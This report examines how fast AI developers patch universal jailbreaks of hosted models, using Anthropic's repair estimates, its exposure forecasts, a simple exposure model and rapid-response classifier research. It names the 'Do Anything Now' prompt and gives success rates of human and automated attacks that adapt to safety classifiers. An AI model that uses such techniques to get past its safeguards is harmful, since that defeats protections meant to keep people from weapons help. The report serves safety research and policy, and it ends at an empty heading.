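# How quickly AI developers should fix universal jailbreaks found after release

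## What a universal jailbreak is and what counts as fixing one

A universal jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets past its safeguards on most of the harmful requests in a field such as biological weapons or hacking. Companies that offer AI models as an online service train the models to refuse these requests and add filters that block dangerous exchanges. Researchers and hobbyists regularly find ways around both. When somebody reports a universal jailbreak, the developer can usually fix it, but the fix takes time, and until then anyone who knows the method can keep using it. In 2026, developers, governments and outside researchers began to argue about this delay.

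Experts who look for universal jailbreaks tend to find them. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI, a government body that tests models) reported that his team had jailbroken every model it had tried. Safeguards had still improved, since the team needed about 10 minutes to jailbreak one model and more than seven hours to jailbreak another released six months later. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, the safety researchers Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) describe research that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple public techniques. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in its June 2026 *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* that it suspects no provider can currently achieve perfect resistance. If that is right, preventing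 misuse depends partly on how quickly developers fix the jailbreaks that are found.

### Universal and narrow jailbreaks

A jailbreak wraps a forbidden request in extra text that leads the model to answer it anyway. Suppose a bookshop runs an AI assistant and forbids it to give away the ending of any detective novel. One customer discovers that an oddly phrased question about the cover of one book makes the assistant name the murderer. The trick works only on that book, so it is a narrow jailbreak, a method that unlocks only one or a few specific behaviours. Another customer writes a universal jailbreak, a paragraph that gets the ending of nearly every novel in the shop when pasted in front of any question.

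Definitions of a "universal" jailbreak differ in breadth. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, applies the term to text that works when added to many different requests, even in unrelated domains. Its example is "Do Anything Now", an early ChatGPT prompt that worked for hacking, weapons and sexual content. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) defines a highly effective universal jailbreak more narrowly, as one that extracts detailed and accurate information for most questions within one domain. The narrower definition is more useful for discussing fixes, because developers guard some domains far more heavily than others. Davies said his team took around five hours to break one model on biological misuse and around 10 minutes on other harmful topics.

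Universality is a matter of degree even within a domain, and Anthropic treats it that way. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a system that grades jailbreaks partly by their scope, according to Ferreira's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (2026).

Universality matters because some harmful projects need many answers. Anthropic expects that a person without expertise trying to build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon would have to ask a model dozens of questions over weeks or months. With narrow jailbreaks, that person would need a new jailbreak at almost every step. In a public challenge on an early version of Anthropic's filters, 339 participants got past the filters on a first question about chemical weapons, but only four managed all eight questions. Those four needed an estimated 50 hours on average,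 and they spent at least three more hours on the last question after getting answers to the other seven. For this reason, Anthropic stated in 2025 that its protections against CBRN misuse do not aim to stop non-universal jailbreaks.

The same reasoning explains why a temporary jailbreak might be tolerable. If a weapons project needs months of advice, a jailbreak that works for two days supplies only a fraction of it. But the argument depends on the project being slow. Anthropic acknowledged that a novice might instead extract a complete plan quickly and carry it out without further help, but "provisionally" left that possibility out of its main analysis. The assumption is weaker still for hacking, where one answer that reveals an unknown flaw in widely used software can be dangerous by itself. Under Anthropic's draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, such an answer can raise the rating of a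 narrow jailbreak.

### The safeguards a developer can change

A hosted model, which runs on the developer's or a partner's servers, usually has several layers of protection. Anthropic lists safety training, classifiers, offline monitoring and access controls for Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026. Developers can change some of these layers much faster than others.

Safety training teaches the model itself to refuse. Fixing a jailbreak at this layer is seldom quick, because the refusals are stored in the model's weights, the numbers that training sets. Developers have to train the model further and check that nothing else has broken.

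Classifiers are smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers in real time and block those they classify as dangerous. Because they are separate from the main model, a developer can retrain one in hours, although deploying it in live products may take days. The developer can also make a classifier stricter. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests that the classifier blocks anyway to be surer of catching the harmful ones. Anthropic considers a jailbreak minor if it unlocks only requests in this band. A wider margin stops more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests (false positives). A developer can also loosen a classifier, as Anthropic later did with Fable 5's biology classifier so that it would block fewer harmless questions.

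Offline monitoring means reviewing conversations after they happen. Anthropic points out that it can use slower and stronger classifiers than live traffic permits, but it comes too late to block the first harmful answer. It also requires logs. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days so its staff can investigate jailbreaks, and admits that this policy hurts customer relations.

Access controls determine who may use the model and on what terms. A developer can suspend an account within hours, or withdraw a vetted customer's exemption from classifiers. At the extreme, it can close the model to everyone.

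A patch is any change to a deployed system that stops a known jailbreak from working, most often a retrained classifier. An interim mitigation is a quick, often disruptive measure that reduces harm until the patch is ready, such as greatly widening the safety margin or temporarily removing a feature.

Developers cannot patch open-weight models in this way. Once a company publishes a model's weights, anybody can download them and run the model on their own machines, where the company has no classifier, no logs and no accounts to suspend. They can also remove the trained refusals, as Davies noted. Zico Kolter of the safety company Gray Swan, quoted in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, said that people who host an open-weight model themselves want reasonable alignment built in from the start. The company can publish a safer version later, but it cannot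 recall the copies people have already downloaded. A promise to fix jailbreaks within some number of days therefore makes sense only for hosted models.

### When the clock starts and stops

A jailbreak goes through several stages between discovery and full repair, and delay can occur at any of them. A report has to reach the right people, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that many developers offer no official way to report a jailbreak. Staff then have to confirm that the method works, and developers reject some claims at this stage. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* covers one such case, in which a hacker claimed success shortly after the model's launch and Anthropic replied that it was not a real jailbreak.

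Fixing a jailbreak on one product does not mean it is fixed everywhere the model is available. A developer may offer the same model through its own chat application, a coding tool, a programming interface and several cloud companies. When Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 after a suspension in the summer of 2026, it began with its own products on 1 July, and Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's platforms were to follow "as quickly as possible". A developer may have to release a patch in the same stages.

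An invented case makes the consequences plain.

| Date | Stage | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 May | Exists | A user works out a universal jailbreak and starts using it in private |
| 15 May | Reported | A researcher finds the same method and tells the developer |
| 16 May | Confirmed | Staff reproduce it |
| 17 May | Interim mitigation | The developer widens the safety margin, which stops most attempts and many harmless requests |
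| 18 May | Fixed on one product | A retrained classifier goes live in the developer's chat application |
| 23 May | Fixed everywhere | The last cloud platform receives the new classifier |
| 25 May | Retested | Testers find that the original prompt fails but that a reworded one sometimes works |

The developer now announces that it fixed the jailbreak "in two days". It may be counting from the report to the interim mitigation, when nothing had yet been repaired, or from confirmation to the first patched product, which leaves out the cloud customers. A reader could reasonably take the phrase to mean the time from the first report to a working fix on every affected product. That interval is the patch time, and here it is eight days. A reader might also want to know how long attackers could use the method, including the weeks before anyone reported it. This exposure window lasted 22 days, or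 longer if the reworded prompt counts as the same jailbreak.

Patch time is the fairer test of a developer's speed, since developers can't fix a flaw they don't know about. The exposure window better reflects the danger, but it is much harder to measure because the date of first use is usually unknown, and logs that go back 30 days can't show anything earlier. If most of the exposure window falls before the report, patching faster will shorten it only a little, and finding jailbreaks sooner may do more good.

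### How complete a fix has to be

Reworded prompts like the one in the last row of the table are ordinary. If the bookshop blocks the exact paragraph its customer wrote, the customer can rephrase it and try again. Classifiers learn what to block from examples, and, as CNAS explains, no model generalises perfectly from its examples, so some attacks can still get through. A patch that stops the reported wording may do little against close variants unless the developer has trained and tested it on those as well.

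Success rates need careful reading for the same reason. After Amazon researchers found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that, by its own account, blocks the specific technique in over 99% of cases. That is a strong result, but it does not cover techniques nobody has reported. If one attempt in a hundred succeeded, and attempts were independent, a person who tried a hundred times would have about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic says that what gets through is not detailed enough to help an attacker. A hundred blocked attempts from one account would presumably also attract attention. The company acknowledged that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

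A developer learns which kind of fix it has by retesting. Outsiders can also retest, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests models, examined Fable 5's safeguards before and after the change. Retesting can increasingly be automated too. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that an automated attack system had matched or beaten the best human submission in all 24 pairings of a test question with a biological weapons classifier. The system took 24 to 48 hours, while the company's bug bounties, which pay outside researchers for reporting flaws, took weeks to months. Anthropic made the comparison itself, and only for finding new jailbreaks. But if the system works as well on new patches, developers would have little excuse for declaring a jailbreak fixed without first attacking the fix.

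### Estimates, goals, commitments and duties

Statements about repair times also differ in how firmly they commit a company. When Anthropic wrote in 2025 that adjustments to its classifiers "can often be done in 1-10 days", it was giving an estimate, so a repair that took 15 days would not have broken a promise.

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals that the company says it will try to reach, with target dates, and warns that they may change. *Previous goals*, Anthropic's archive of earlier versions, records that the company moved the first phase of a security project from 15 May to 30 September 2026 because it wanted the staff and resources elsewhere. The archive also includes a safeguard-testing goal that the company met early, after having only "moderate confidence" that it would meet it. None of the public goals in force on 19 October 2026 sets a limit on patch time.

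A voluntary commitment goes further, because the company states what it will do and others can hold it to that. A patch-time commitment would be a stated limit on patch time, but many promises that sound like one are narrower. In June 2026 Anthropic promised that for the most severe class of jailbreaks it would "immediately begin deploying preliminary mitigations upon confirmation of severity". In the invented case, that promise would cover the step from 16 to 17 May and leave the other seven days of patch time without a limit. In its 2025 report, Anthropic promised that if it learns of a change that could materially weaken its case for the safeguards, such as universal jailbreaks becoming publicly available, a named officer will investigate and take corrective action within 30 days. Even this promise sets no deadline for patching a given jailbreak.

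A legal duty binds a company whether or not it agrees. For example, Anthropic objected to the US government's directive of 12 June 2026, which barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5, but complied with it. That directive governed who could use the model, whereas deadlines for fixing jailbreaks are set unilaterally by developers in the experience that Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe. Their article mentions mandatory deadlines only as something that an independent clearinghouse for jailbreak reports, which does not yet exist, might one day make possible.

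## Anthropic's 2025 estimate of one to ten days per fix

Anthropic's figure of "1-10 days" dates from May 2025, when the company released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company added them as a precaution because it could not rule out that the model was dangerous enough to need them. The new classifiers at first covered only biological weapons, and were mainly meant to keep people with a basic scientific education from getting substantial help in making them.

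Anthropic's policy required it to explain in writing why these protections were good enough. The explanation had to cover repairs, because the company did not claim that its classifiers would stop every jailbreak.

### The rapid remediation criterion

Anthropic called its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) "a public commitment" not to release models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. The policy required ASL-3 models to have safeguards "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" them, and rapid remediation was one of its seven criteria for showing this.

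To meet the policy's requirement, Anthropic had to show that it would find and fix jailbreaks quickly enough to keep its system from making anyone meaningfully more capable of causing a catastrophe. The policy suggested quick patching, keeping logs and, where appropriate, going to law enforcement, but it didn't specify a number of days. A fix was fast enough if attackers gained nothing important before it arrived, so judging its speed required judging what they could do in that time.

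The criterion covered finding a jailbreak as well as fixing it, so it was closer to the exposure window than to patch time. A company that patched every reported jailbreak within an hour could still fail if attackers were using others it didn't know about.

Anthropic thought it could not confidently quantify the risk of catastrophe, so it interpreted the standard qualitatively. It would identify the most likely ways AI could help someone obtain such a weapon and put "significant obstacles" in the way. It rejected a stricter interpretation that would require safeguards to be 100% effective, citing the criterion on rapid remediation as evidence that the policy was written on the assumption that some defences would fail. That reading is fair, because a rule about repairs is only needed if some defences fail. But it left Anthropic to decide how much failure was acceptable under its own criterion.

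### Two tiers and four factors

By October 2024, Anthropic had proposed, in plans it labelled non-binding, to retrain its classifiers quickly after a jailbreak. If it could not patch a jailbreak immediately, it would adjust the model's prompting to reinforce the safety limits. The plans did not include timeframes.

By May 2025 Anthropic had divided its responses into two tiers. The faster tier is adjusting the classifiers while leaving the rest of the system largely alone, and these adjustments "can often be done in 1-10 days". The slower tier is for sophisticated attacks that expose a fundamental weakness, which might require a new defence or a change to the system's architecture. Anthropic expected that work to take weeks to months.

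Anthropic wrote "often" without estimating what share of jailbreaks would need the slower tier, or how many in the faster tier would take longer than ten days. It also did not specify whether the count starts when a jailbreak is reported or when it is confirmed, or whether it ends when the first product has the fix or when the last one does. In its companion document of the same month, Anthropic wrote that it was "aiming" to reinforce its classifiers within "days to weeks", a range that extends past ten days. Anthropic based its optimism partly on an experiment in which it produced a new classifier in under an hour.

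Four factors determine which response Anthropic chooses and how soon it acts:

- whether the jailbreak is publicly known
- how good it is, meaning how many questions it works on and how much of the model's ability it preserves
- what resources each possible response would take
- how much each response would disrupt legitimate users

Anthropic published no rule for weighing these factors against each other. A widely known jailbreak that produces full-quality answers would presumably be fixed first. One known only to the researcher who reported it might wait, especially if the available fix would block many harmless biology questions. Two equally powerful jailbreaks could therefore take very different amounts of time to fix, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the slower fix was deliberate or due to a lack of staff.

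### One day in five to ten

Anthropic expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available "1 day out of 5–10, or less", which is at most 10% to 20% of the time.

The forecast covers only publicly known jailbreaks that do not badly degrade the model's answers. By "publicly known", Anthropic meant that a person could readily find the jailbreak by searching the internet for terms like "jailbreak", so a method that circulates in a private chat group does not count. The forecast is for a share of days, which depends on how often new jailbreaks appear as well as how long each one lasts.

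Anthropic gave several reasons for its confidence. Intensive red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, had found very few such jailbreaks. The classifiers covered few topics, and legitimate users who were blocked could apply for an exemption, so few people had an innocent reason to look for a way around them. The company expected to notice public jailbreaks through its bug bounty and contractors who watch forums and black markets. It also expected each repair to make the system more robust, because training against one kind of jailbreak seemed to protect against others. These are sensible reasons to expect a low number, but none of them leads specifically to 10% or 20%, and Anthropic did not publish a calculation.

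Anthropic thought it "very likely" that, if the forecast proved badly wrong, the company would be able to notice and "consider costly remediations". This is not a promise to adopt them, and Anthropic described the possible measures it listed as examples "rather than commitments".

The statements from May 2025 therefore differ a great deal in force.

| What Anthropic stated in May 2025 | Time given | Status |
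|---|---|---|
| It will find and fix compromises before they meaningfully raise the risk of catastrophe | None | Promise, under a voluntary policy |
| It can adjust classifiers | Often 1 to 10 days | Estimate |
| It may need new defences for deeper flaws | Weeks to months | Estimate |
| It will reinforce classifiers after a jailbreak | Days to weeks | Aim |
| Effective public universal jailbreaks will be available | One day in 5 to 10, or less | Forecast |

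Anthropic's promise to fix jailbreaks does not specify a number of days, and the figures it gave elsewhere, including the estimate of one to ten days per fix, are not commitments. The only firm deadline in days was the 30-day limit on investigating and correcting anything that seriously weakened the company's case.

The forecast also left out periods when the classifiers that check answers break down and harmful answers get through. Anthropic would regard that as somewhat like having a universal jailbreak available, "although worse", but expected such periods to be rare. In August 2026 the company disclosed that contractors' chats had run for eleven months without its biological weapons filters, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. This traffic does not fit neatly into the forecast because contractors are not anonymous members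 of the public. Still, filters can be off for reasons unrelated to jailbreaks, and faster patching would not shorten such gaps.

### Why short windows might be tolerable

Anthropic's case for tolerating short windows depends on how people make these weapons. The company considered attackers who have some technical training but are not experts. After consulting specialists from Deloitte and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, among others, Anthropic concluded that the work demands knowledge and skill, often fails, and frequently has one or more bottleneck steps. A novice would therefore run into trouble repeatedly, and fixing a jailbreak within days would cut off the model's help while most of the work was still to be done.

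Some of the company's test results support this. Even people with a working jailbreak had to put effort into each new answer. In the public challenge on chemical weapons questions, participants needed at least 40 rounds of feedback from an automatic grader to get through the sixth question, according to Anthropic. A real attacker would have no such grader. The last question in the challenge took at least three hours. At that rate, 36 questions would take 108 hours, more than anyone could comfortably fit into five days. But the challenge tested an earlier set of classifiers, and a polished jailbreak that anyone can copy from a website might need much less adapting.

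Jailbreaks can also make a model's answers worse. Anthropic ran a trial in which 24 people with scientific backgrounds but no experience in biology spent up to 16 hours planning how to acquire an infectious virus. A third of them had only internet search. Another third also had a model with no safeguards, and the rest had a protected model and a jailbreak written by an expert. Biosecurity specialists graded the plans. The group with the jailbreak did about as well as the group with only internet search, even though it was given an extra day because of technical problems. The group with the unprotected model did significantly better than both.

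The result is encouraging for that particular jailbreak. But each group had only eight people, so the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit, and Anthropic warned against assuming that other jailbreaks degrade answers as much. The scores from the public challenge are even weaker evidence. Successful jailbreaks usually produced less detail than an unprotected model (an average of 6.0 points against 9.6 on the sixth question), but slightly more on the second question. Anthropic thought much of the gap arose because participants moved on as soon as they had a passing answer.

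### Plans made in one window and used later

The virus trial also supports an objection to Anthropic's argument. People with an unprotected model wrote significantly better plans within two days, which is well within the one to ten days estimated for a fix. A jailbreak that preserved the model's full ability could presumably have given them the same help. A better plan is still far from a weapon, because laboratory work can fail in ways that no plan anticipates, but it gives an attacker who has to fix those failures alone a better starting position.

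Anthropic admitted that it had no confident view of how likely this was. It argued that someone with weeks or months to spend is "far more likely to benefit from sustained and iterative advice" than from a shorter interaction. It added that its classifiers are also meant to block short requests, and that most jailbreaks seemed to degrade the answers, often severely. It conceded that it was harder to be sure of the protection in this case.

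The main argument in this reply is that using a model for longer is more useful than using it briefly. That is surely true, but brief use may still be valuable, and an attacker who can get only a weekend with the model will still use it. The argument about degraded answers is stronger, provided that future jailbreaks also degrade them.

### Several windows in a row

An attacker could also save up questions and ask them whenever a new jailbreak appears. A three-month project would include about nine days of access if public jailbreaks are available one day in ten, and about 18 if they are available one day in five. So a patient attacker could get substantial help even if Anthropic's forecast is correct.

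An attacker who depends on a series of short-lived jailbreaks would have to learn a new method each time, and some questions would come up only when an experiment failed, possibly weeks before the next jailbreak was available. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that someone relying on attacks that work only briefly "would likely struggle to get useful guidance across an extended project". This is plausible for troubleshooting in the laboratory but less convincing for stages such as planning and choosing equipment, where a delay of a few weeks may not matter. Anthropic did not report a test of intermittent access, although its virus trial could be adapted to test this by giving participants the model only on some days.

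### Jailbreaks that nobody reports

If an attacker finds a universal jailbreak and keeps it secret, the period for fixing it never begins, so a promise to fix reported jailbreaks within a day would make no difference.

Anthropic answered this objection by arguing that an attacker was unlikely to find or buy a private jailbreak that could be used for months. The attacker would have to discover it well before everyone else who was looking, including bounty hunters, hobbyists who post their finds and professional testers. A buyer would need a seller who dealt only with people unwilling to report the jailbreak for a reward, and the purchase would add a risk of detection.

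The strength of this answer depends on how many people are looking for jailbreaks and how well Anthropic pays them. In 2025 the bounty paid between $1,500 and $26,000. Anthropic calculated that the top payment came to $520 an hour for a skilled person who needed 50 hours. By February 2026 it was paying up to $45,000 and had averaged more than 100 active participants a month. But participants test their methods against only eight set questions, and an attacker with different questions may look for jailbreaks in places they don't. Someone who finds a jailbreak could also sell it to a buyer who pays more than the bounty. Anthropic recognised that danger and asked its contractors to look for jailbreaks on sale.

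In 2025 Anthropic called it "unlikely" that an attacker would find a private universal jailbreak alone, but in February 2026 it called this "plausible". It also reported that extensive testing had found only a limited number of universal jailbreaks, and that many of them exploited overlapping weaknesses, so a patch for one might close others that nobody had reported. Its contractors had found no universal jailbreaks in the private spaces they tried to enter, but Anthropic acknowledged that it could not tell whether there were none to find or the contractors had failed to get into the right places. It had also begun "de-emphasizing offline monitoring", which it had listed in 2025 as a possible way to spot jailbreaks in use.

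### How discovery and repair combine

A simple mathematical model helps check whether repairs that take one to ten days fit a forecast of one day in five to ten. The arithmetic is this report's, not Anthropic's.

Suppose that new public jailbreaks appear independently of each other at an average rate of r per day, and that each one works for T days before a patch stops it. At any given moment, at least one jailbreak is open if at least one has appeared during the previous T days. The average number appearing in that time is rT, and for independent random events the chance that none appears is e^(−rT). The share of time with at least one jailbreak open is therefore:

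1 − e^(−rT)

If one jailbreak appears every 30 days and each lasts five days, rT is 5/30, or about 0.17, and the share is about 15%. The table gives results for other cases.

| Days each jailbreak lasts | One new jailbreak a month | One new jailbreak a week |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 13% |
| 5 | 15% | 51% |
| 10 | 28% | 76% |

If one new jailbreak appears each month, five-day repairs fit Anthropic's forecast but ten-day repairs do not. If one appears each week, five-day repairs leave the model vulnerable about half the time. To keep it vulnerable less than 10% of the time, Anthropic would need to fix each jailbreak within about 3.2 days at one a month, or about 18 hours at one a week.

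The slow tier matters more than one would expect from its rarity. When repair times vary, the formula still works if T is their average. If twelve jailbreaks appear in a year and each takes three days to close, at least one is open about 10% of the time. If one of the twelve takes six weeks instead, the average repair time rises to just over six days, and at least one jailbreak is open about 19% of the time. A single deep flaw each year would use up most of the margin in Anthropic's forecast, even if staff fixed everything else quickly.

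Real jailbreaks are probably less independent than this. One published method may lead to several variants within days, and a single patch may close them all. For the same number of jailbreaks, clustering means more of them overlap, so at least one is open for a smaller share of the time. But each open period may last longer, and long periods are the most dangerous under Anthropic's argument about weapons projects. T also includes the time before Anthropic notices a public jailbreak, so it can exceed patch time.

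Attackers can also switch between companies. Suppose four developers offered equally capable models, each with one new jailbreak a month lasting five days. At least one model would be vulnerable about 49% of the time, though each developer could truthfully report 15% for its own model.

### What happened to the estimate

In February 2026 Anthropic compared the forecast with nine months of experience. It had not learned of any publicly known universal jailbreaks against its ASL-3 classifiers since May 2025, a better result than it had predicted. Researchers had reported some privately, through the bounty and other testing. Anthropic had fixed all but the most recent, but said the jailbreaks "took longer to remediate than we had hoped". It gave no figures for the repair times.

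If public jailbreaks had been appearing once a month, nine months without one would be extremely unlikely. Even at one every three months, the chance would be only about 5%. So public jailbreaks were probably rarer than that, assuming Anthropic noticed them all. At one every three months, repairs could take more than nine days before the share passed 10%. The forecast held because so few jailbreaks became public, and it would probably have held with fairly slow repairs, so we can't tell from this whether Anthropic could have coped with more jailbreaks.

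The rate could rise if attackers built an automated attack system like Anthropic's, which rivals the best bounty hunters, and published the jailbreaks it found. Repair times that were harmless in 2025 would then matter a great deal.

Private jailbreaks are the better test of repair speed because Anthropic had to repair them. The slow results may partly reflect the company's priorities, since public availability is one of its four factors and a privately reported jailbreak can seem less urgent. Anthropic kept the four factors in its February report but dropped the tiers of "1-10 days" and "weeks to months". It quoted the old forecast of one day in five to ten but concluded only that effective public jailbreaks were "rare". It added that it was working to improve repair times and would return to the subject in its next Risk Report.

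Anthropic dropped the criterion in the same month. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, does not require rapid remediation. Anthropic instead promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, with classifiers "at least as robust" as its first ones. This sets a minimum for the classifiers' robustness but not for how quickly the company repairs them. The listed protections include several ways of finding jailbreaks, such as bounties and red-teaming, but not the ability to fix them quickly.

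Part of the old idea remains in the policy's recommendations for the whole industry. Developers should make a strong case that their safeguards are "difficult to reliably, sustainably circumvent via jailbreaking". A jailbreak that stops working after two days is arguably not sustainable, so quick fixes could help make that case. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, Anthropic still expects to meet this recommendation but "cannot make guarantees" against attackers who keep adapting.

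Anthropic gave two reasons for changing its approach. The first was that a developer that holds back alone may leave the lead to less careful competitors, and the second was that specific lists of required controls had proved "overly rigid" for future models. The first reason partly applies here, since an attacker who loses access to one model can try another. The second applies poorly to rapid remediation, because the old criterion required only that repairs be fast enough to prevent serious harm, without specifying any particular control or number of days.

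In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic says it will maintain the rigour of its protections but "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers", so the figure of one day in five to ten is not a guarantee.

The current policy relies more on disclosure. When Anthropic describes a safeguard in a Risk Report, it commits to keeping its practice consistent with the description or reporting noteworthy departures. The February report described a "range of response options" without giving times, so a two-month repair would not clearly depart from it. Outside reviewers could ask for the missing times, but the policy requires a full external review only in limited circumstances or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, requests one. thezvi (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not requested one for the August 2026 report.

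## How fast a filter can be retrained

Anthropic has built a new classifier in less than an hour, yet by its own account it repaired privately reported jailbreaks more slowly than it had hoped. Training is usually a short step in a repair. Staff also have to gather examples, test the new classifier and release it to customers, and for some jailbreaks they have to redesign the filter.

### How a patch is made

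A good patch stops a whole family of attacks, even if the developer has seen only one of them. Take the bookshop whose assistant gives away the endings of detective novels when a customer pastes in a certain paragraph. Its staff could make a patch in seven steps:

1. They confirm that the paragraph works and save some exchanges in which it did.
2. They ask a language model to write hundreds of variants that use the same trick with different wording and different novels.
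3. They collect harmless requests, such as questions about a novel's price or whether it would suit a child. Without these, the classifier might learn to block every question about detective novels.
4. They train the classifier further on both collections, labelled "block" and "allow".
5. They set a threshold, the danger score above which the classifier blocks an exchange.
6. They test the new classifier for missed attacks, using variants it has not seen, and for false positives, using ordinary customers' questions.
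7. They release it on every product that uses the assistant.

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) introduced the second step in *Rapid Response* and called it "jailbreak proliferation". They noted that outsiders had broken some of the best available defences within hours of release. They proposed that developers watch for new jailbreaks and fix them quickly, rather than wait for an unbreakable defence.

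### Results from a single example

To find out whether this could work, Peng and colleagues built a benchmark from six published types of attack. They ran each type on 100 harmful requests to produce training examples and on another 100 to test the patched system. They then ran an altered version of each type on a further 100 requests. The patched system had not been trained on these versions, which represented jailbreaks that attackers modify after a fix.

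The researchers protected three models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, with a classifier that read incoming requests. For each type of attack, they had a language model attempt 1,000 variants, then compared five ways of using these variants. Retraining the classifier on them worked best. Retraining based on just one successful example of each type cut the success rate of familiar attacks more than 240-fold and that of altered versions of them more than 15-fold. Filters that block text matching a written pattern also worked well against familiar attacks but were much less effective against altered ones.

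Most of the benefit depended on the variants. When the researchers retrained the classifier on only the single examples, about 12% of attacks still succeeded, counting familiar and altered versions together. That fell to about 1.3% when they used the full set of variants. A language model can write variants on demand, so a developer can start on a patch after one report instead of waiting for more.

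But the benchmark was easier for the defence than real attacks would be. The researchers assumed that a developer could recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards, but some may go unnoticed. They also chose the altered versions in advance, so no attacker studied the patched classifier and looked for a way around it. They warned that rapid response may be inadequate where a single answer can cause serious harm.

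### Where the time goes

Anthropic tried the same method on attacks written by people, taken from the testing behind *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a paper by Sharma and colleagues on the type of filter Anthropic now uses. A language model generates training examples for the filter from a constitution, which is a written list of permitted and forbidden content. In the testing, 405 invited participants spent more than 3,000 hours on an early version without finding a universal jailbreak that gave answers as detailed as an unprotected model's.

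Anthropic split about 16,000 of the testers' prompts by date. It trained a classifier on variants of the earlier half and tested it on the later half, where the attackers' success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%. If the halves were equal, successful prompts fell from roughly 880 to about 40.

Splitting the prompts by date made sense, because a patch has to work against attacks that come after it. But the earlier half contained thousands of prompts, far more than a developer gets from a single report. Some testers may also have used the same methods in both halves, which would have made the later attacks easier to recognise.

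Anthropic also reported how long the work took.

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Create the new classifier | 30–40 minutes |
| Evaluate it | 1–2 hours |
| Deploy it in live products | Days, in some cases |

Creating and evaluating the classifier takes between an hour and a half and two hours and 40 minutes. That is 2% to 4% of a three-day repair and about 1% of a ten-day one. Training classifiers twice as fast would hardly shorten a company's patch time, while speeding up its releases would shorten it far more.

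Anthropic didn't explain what takes days, but some of the reasons are easy to guess. A classifier checks every request, so a faulty update could block thousands of paying customers or let dangerous answers through. A careful company would release the update to a small share of users first and watch for problems. Someone also has to decide whether the extra false positives are acceptable, and the update has to reach every product and cloud platform.

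Checking a classifier against real traffic can take even longer. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran a new Anthropic system in the background on live conversations for a month to measure how often it would refuse. The system was a new design, and an urgent patch would not need a month. At the measured refusal rate of 0.05%, 200,000 requests would produce about 100 refusals, and a popular service would receive that many requests quickly.

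### What a patch costs harmless users

In Anthropic's test, the main side effect of retraining was that the classifier wrongly blocked more questions. On a set of graduate-level biology questions, the share wrongly blocked rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic attributed this to the classifier blocking more biology in general.

Any patch can cause a filter to block more harmless requests. Attacks that seek help with biological weapons contain a lot of ordinary biology, and a classifier trained on thousands of them may treat that biology as a sign of danger. The developer can raise the threshold to block fewer requests, but then some attacks get through again. Adding harmless examples to the training data works better because the classifier learns to distinguish them from attacks. Anthropic thought that adding harmless examples of advanced biology would probably undo much of the overblocking.

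Average refusal rates can hide a patch's effect on specialists. Peng and colleagues adjusted their retrained classifier to keep the original system's refusal rate, and found that refusals rose only minimally on a large collection of everyday ChatGPT conversations. But few everyday conversations are about virology, so a patch could make the model much less useful to biologists without changing the overall rate. A developer therefore needs to test it on requests from the people it is most likely to affect.

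Writing and checking good harmless examples takes time, so the fastest patch is often the one that blocks the most harmless requests. A developer facing a dangerous public jailbreak could release such a patch the same day and replace it with a more precise one later.

Anthropic's classifiers have become more precise over time. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a summary of the paper of the same name, describes a prototype that withstood thousands of hours of attacks but refused far too many harmless requests. An updated version refused 0.38% of live traffic, and by January 2026 the rate had fallen to about 0.05%. A company that starts from such a low rate can tolerate a few days of extra refusals from a crude patch.

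### Attackers who adapt

Both experiments used attacks that people or programs had written before the patch existed. The testers in the later half of Anthropic's data were trying to beat the old classifier, so they could not probe the new one as a real attacker would.

In November 2026 Anthropic published results from Anvil, an automated attack system built on Claude. According to 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a Chinese press report, Anthropic had improved a set of classifiers over several versions and tested them in two ways. When it replayed a fixed set of attacks, the share that got through fell from 31.5% to 0.4%, a nearly 80-fold improvement. When Anvil could adapt its attacks to the classifiers' responses, it still succeeded but needed more requests. To succeed in half of its sessions, it needed 9,003 requests against Claude Opus 5.5, up from 2,631, and 3,764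 against Claude Fable 5.1, up from 1,254.

The fix looked almost complete against old attacks but made new ones only about three times as expensive. These classifiers protect the model's hidden reasoning from extraction, so the numbers may differ for classifiers that guard against weapons misuse. But the gap between the two tests is a good reason to distrust any claim of a successful patch that rests only on replaying old attacks.

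Results from real customer traffic were mixed. The success rate of attempts to extract the reasoning fell from 18.6% to 8.1% on Claude Opus 5, and from 33.8% to zero on Fable 5.1. Anthropic warned that it had made other improvements at the same time, so the classifiers may not account for the whole drop.

### Flaws that need a new design

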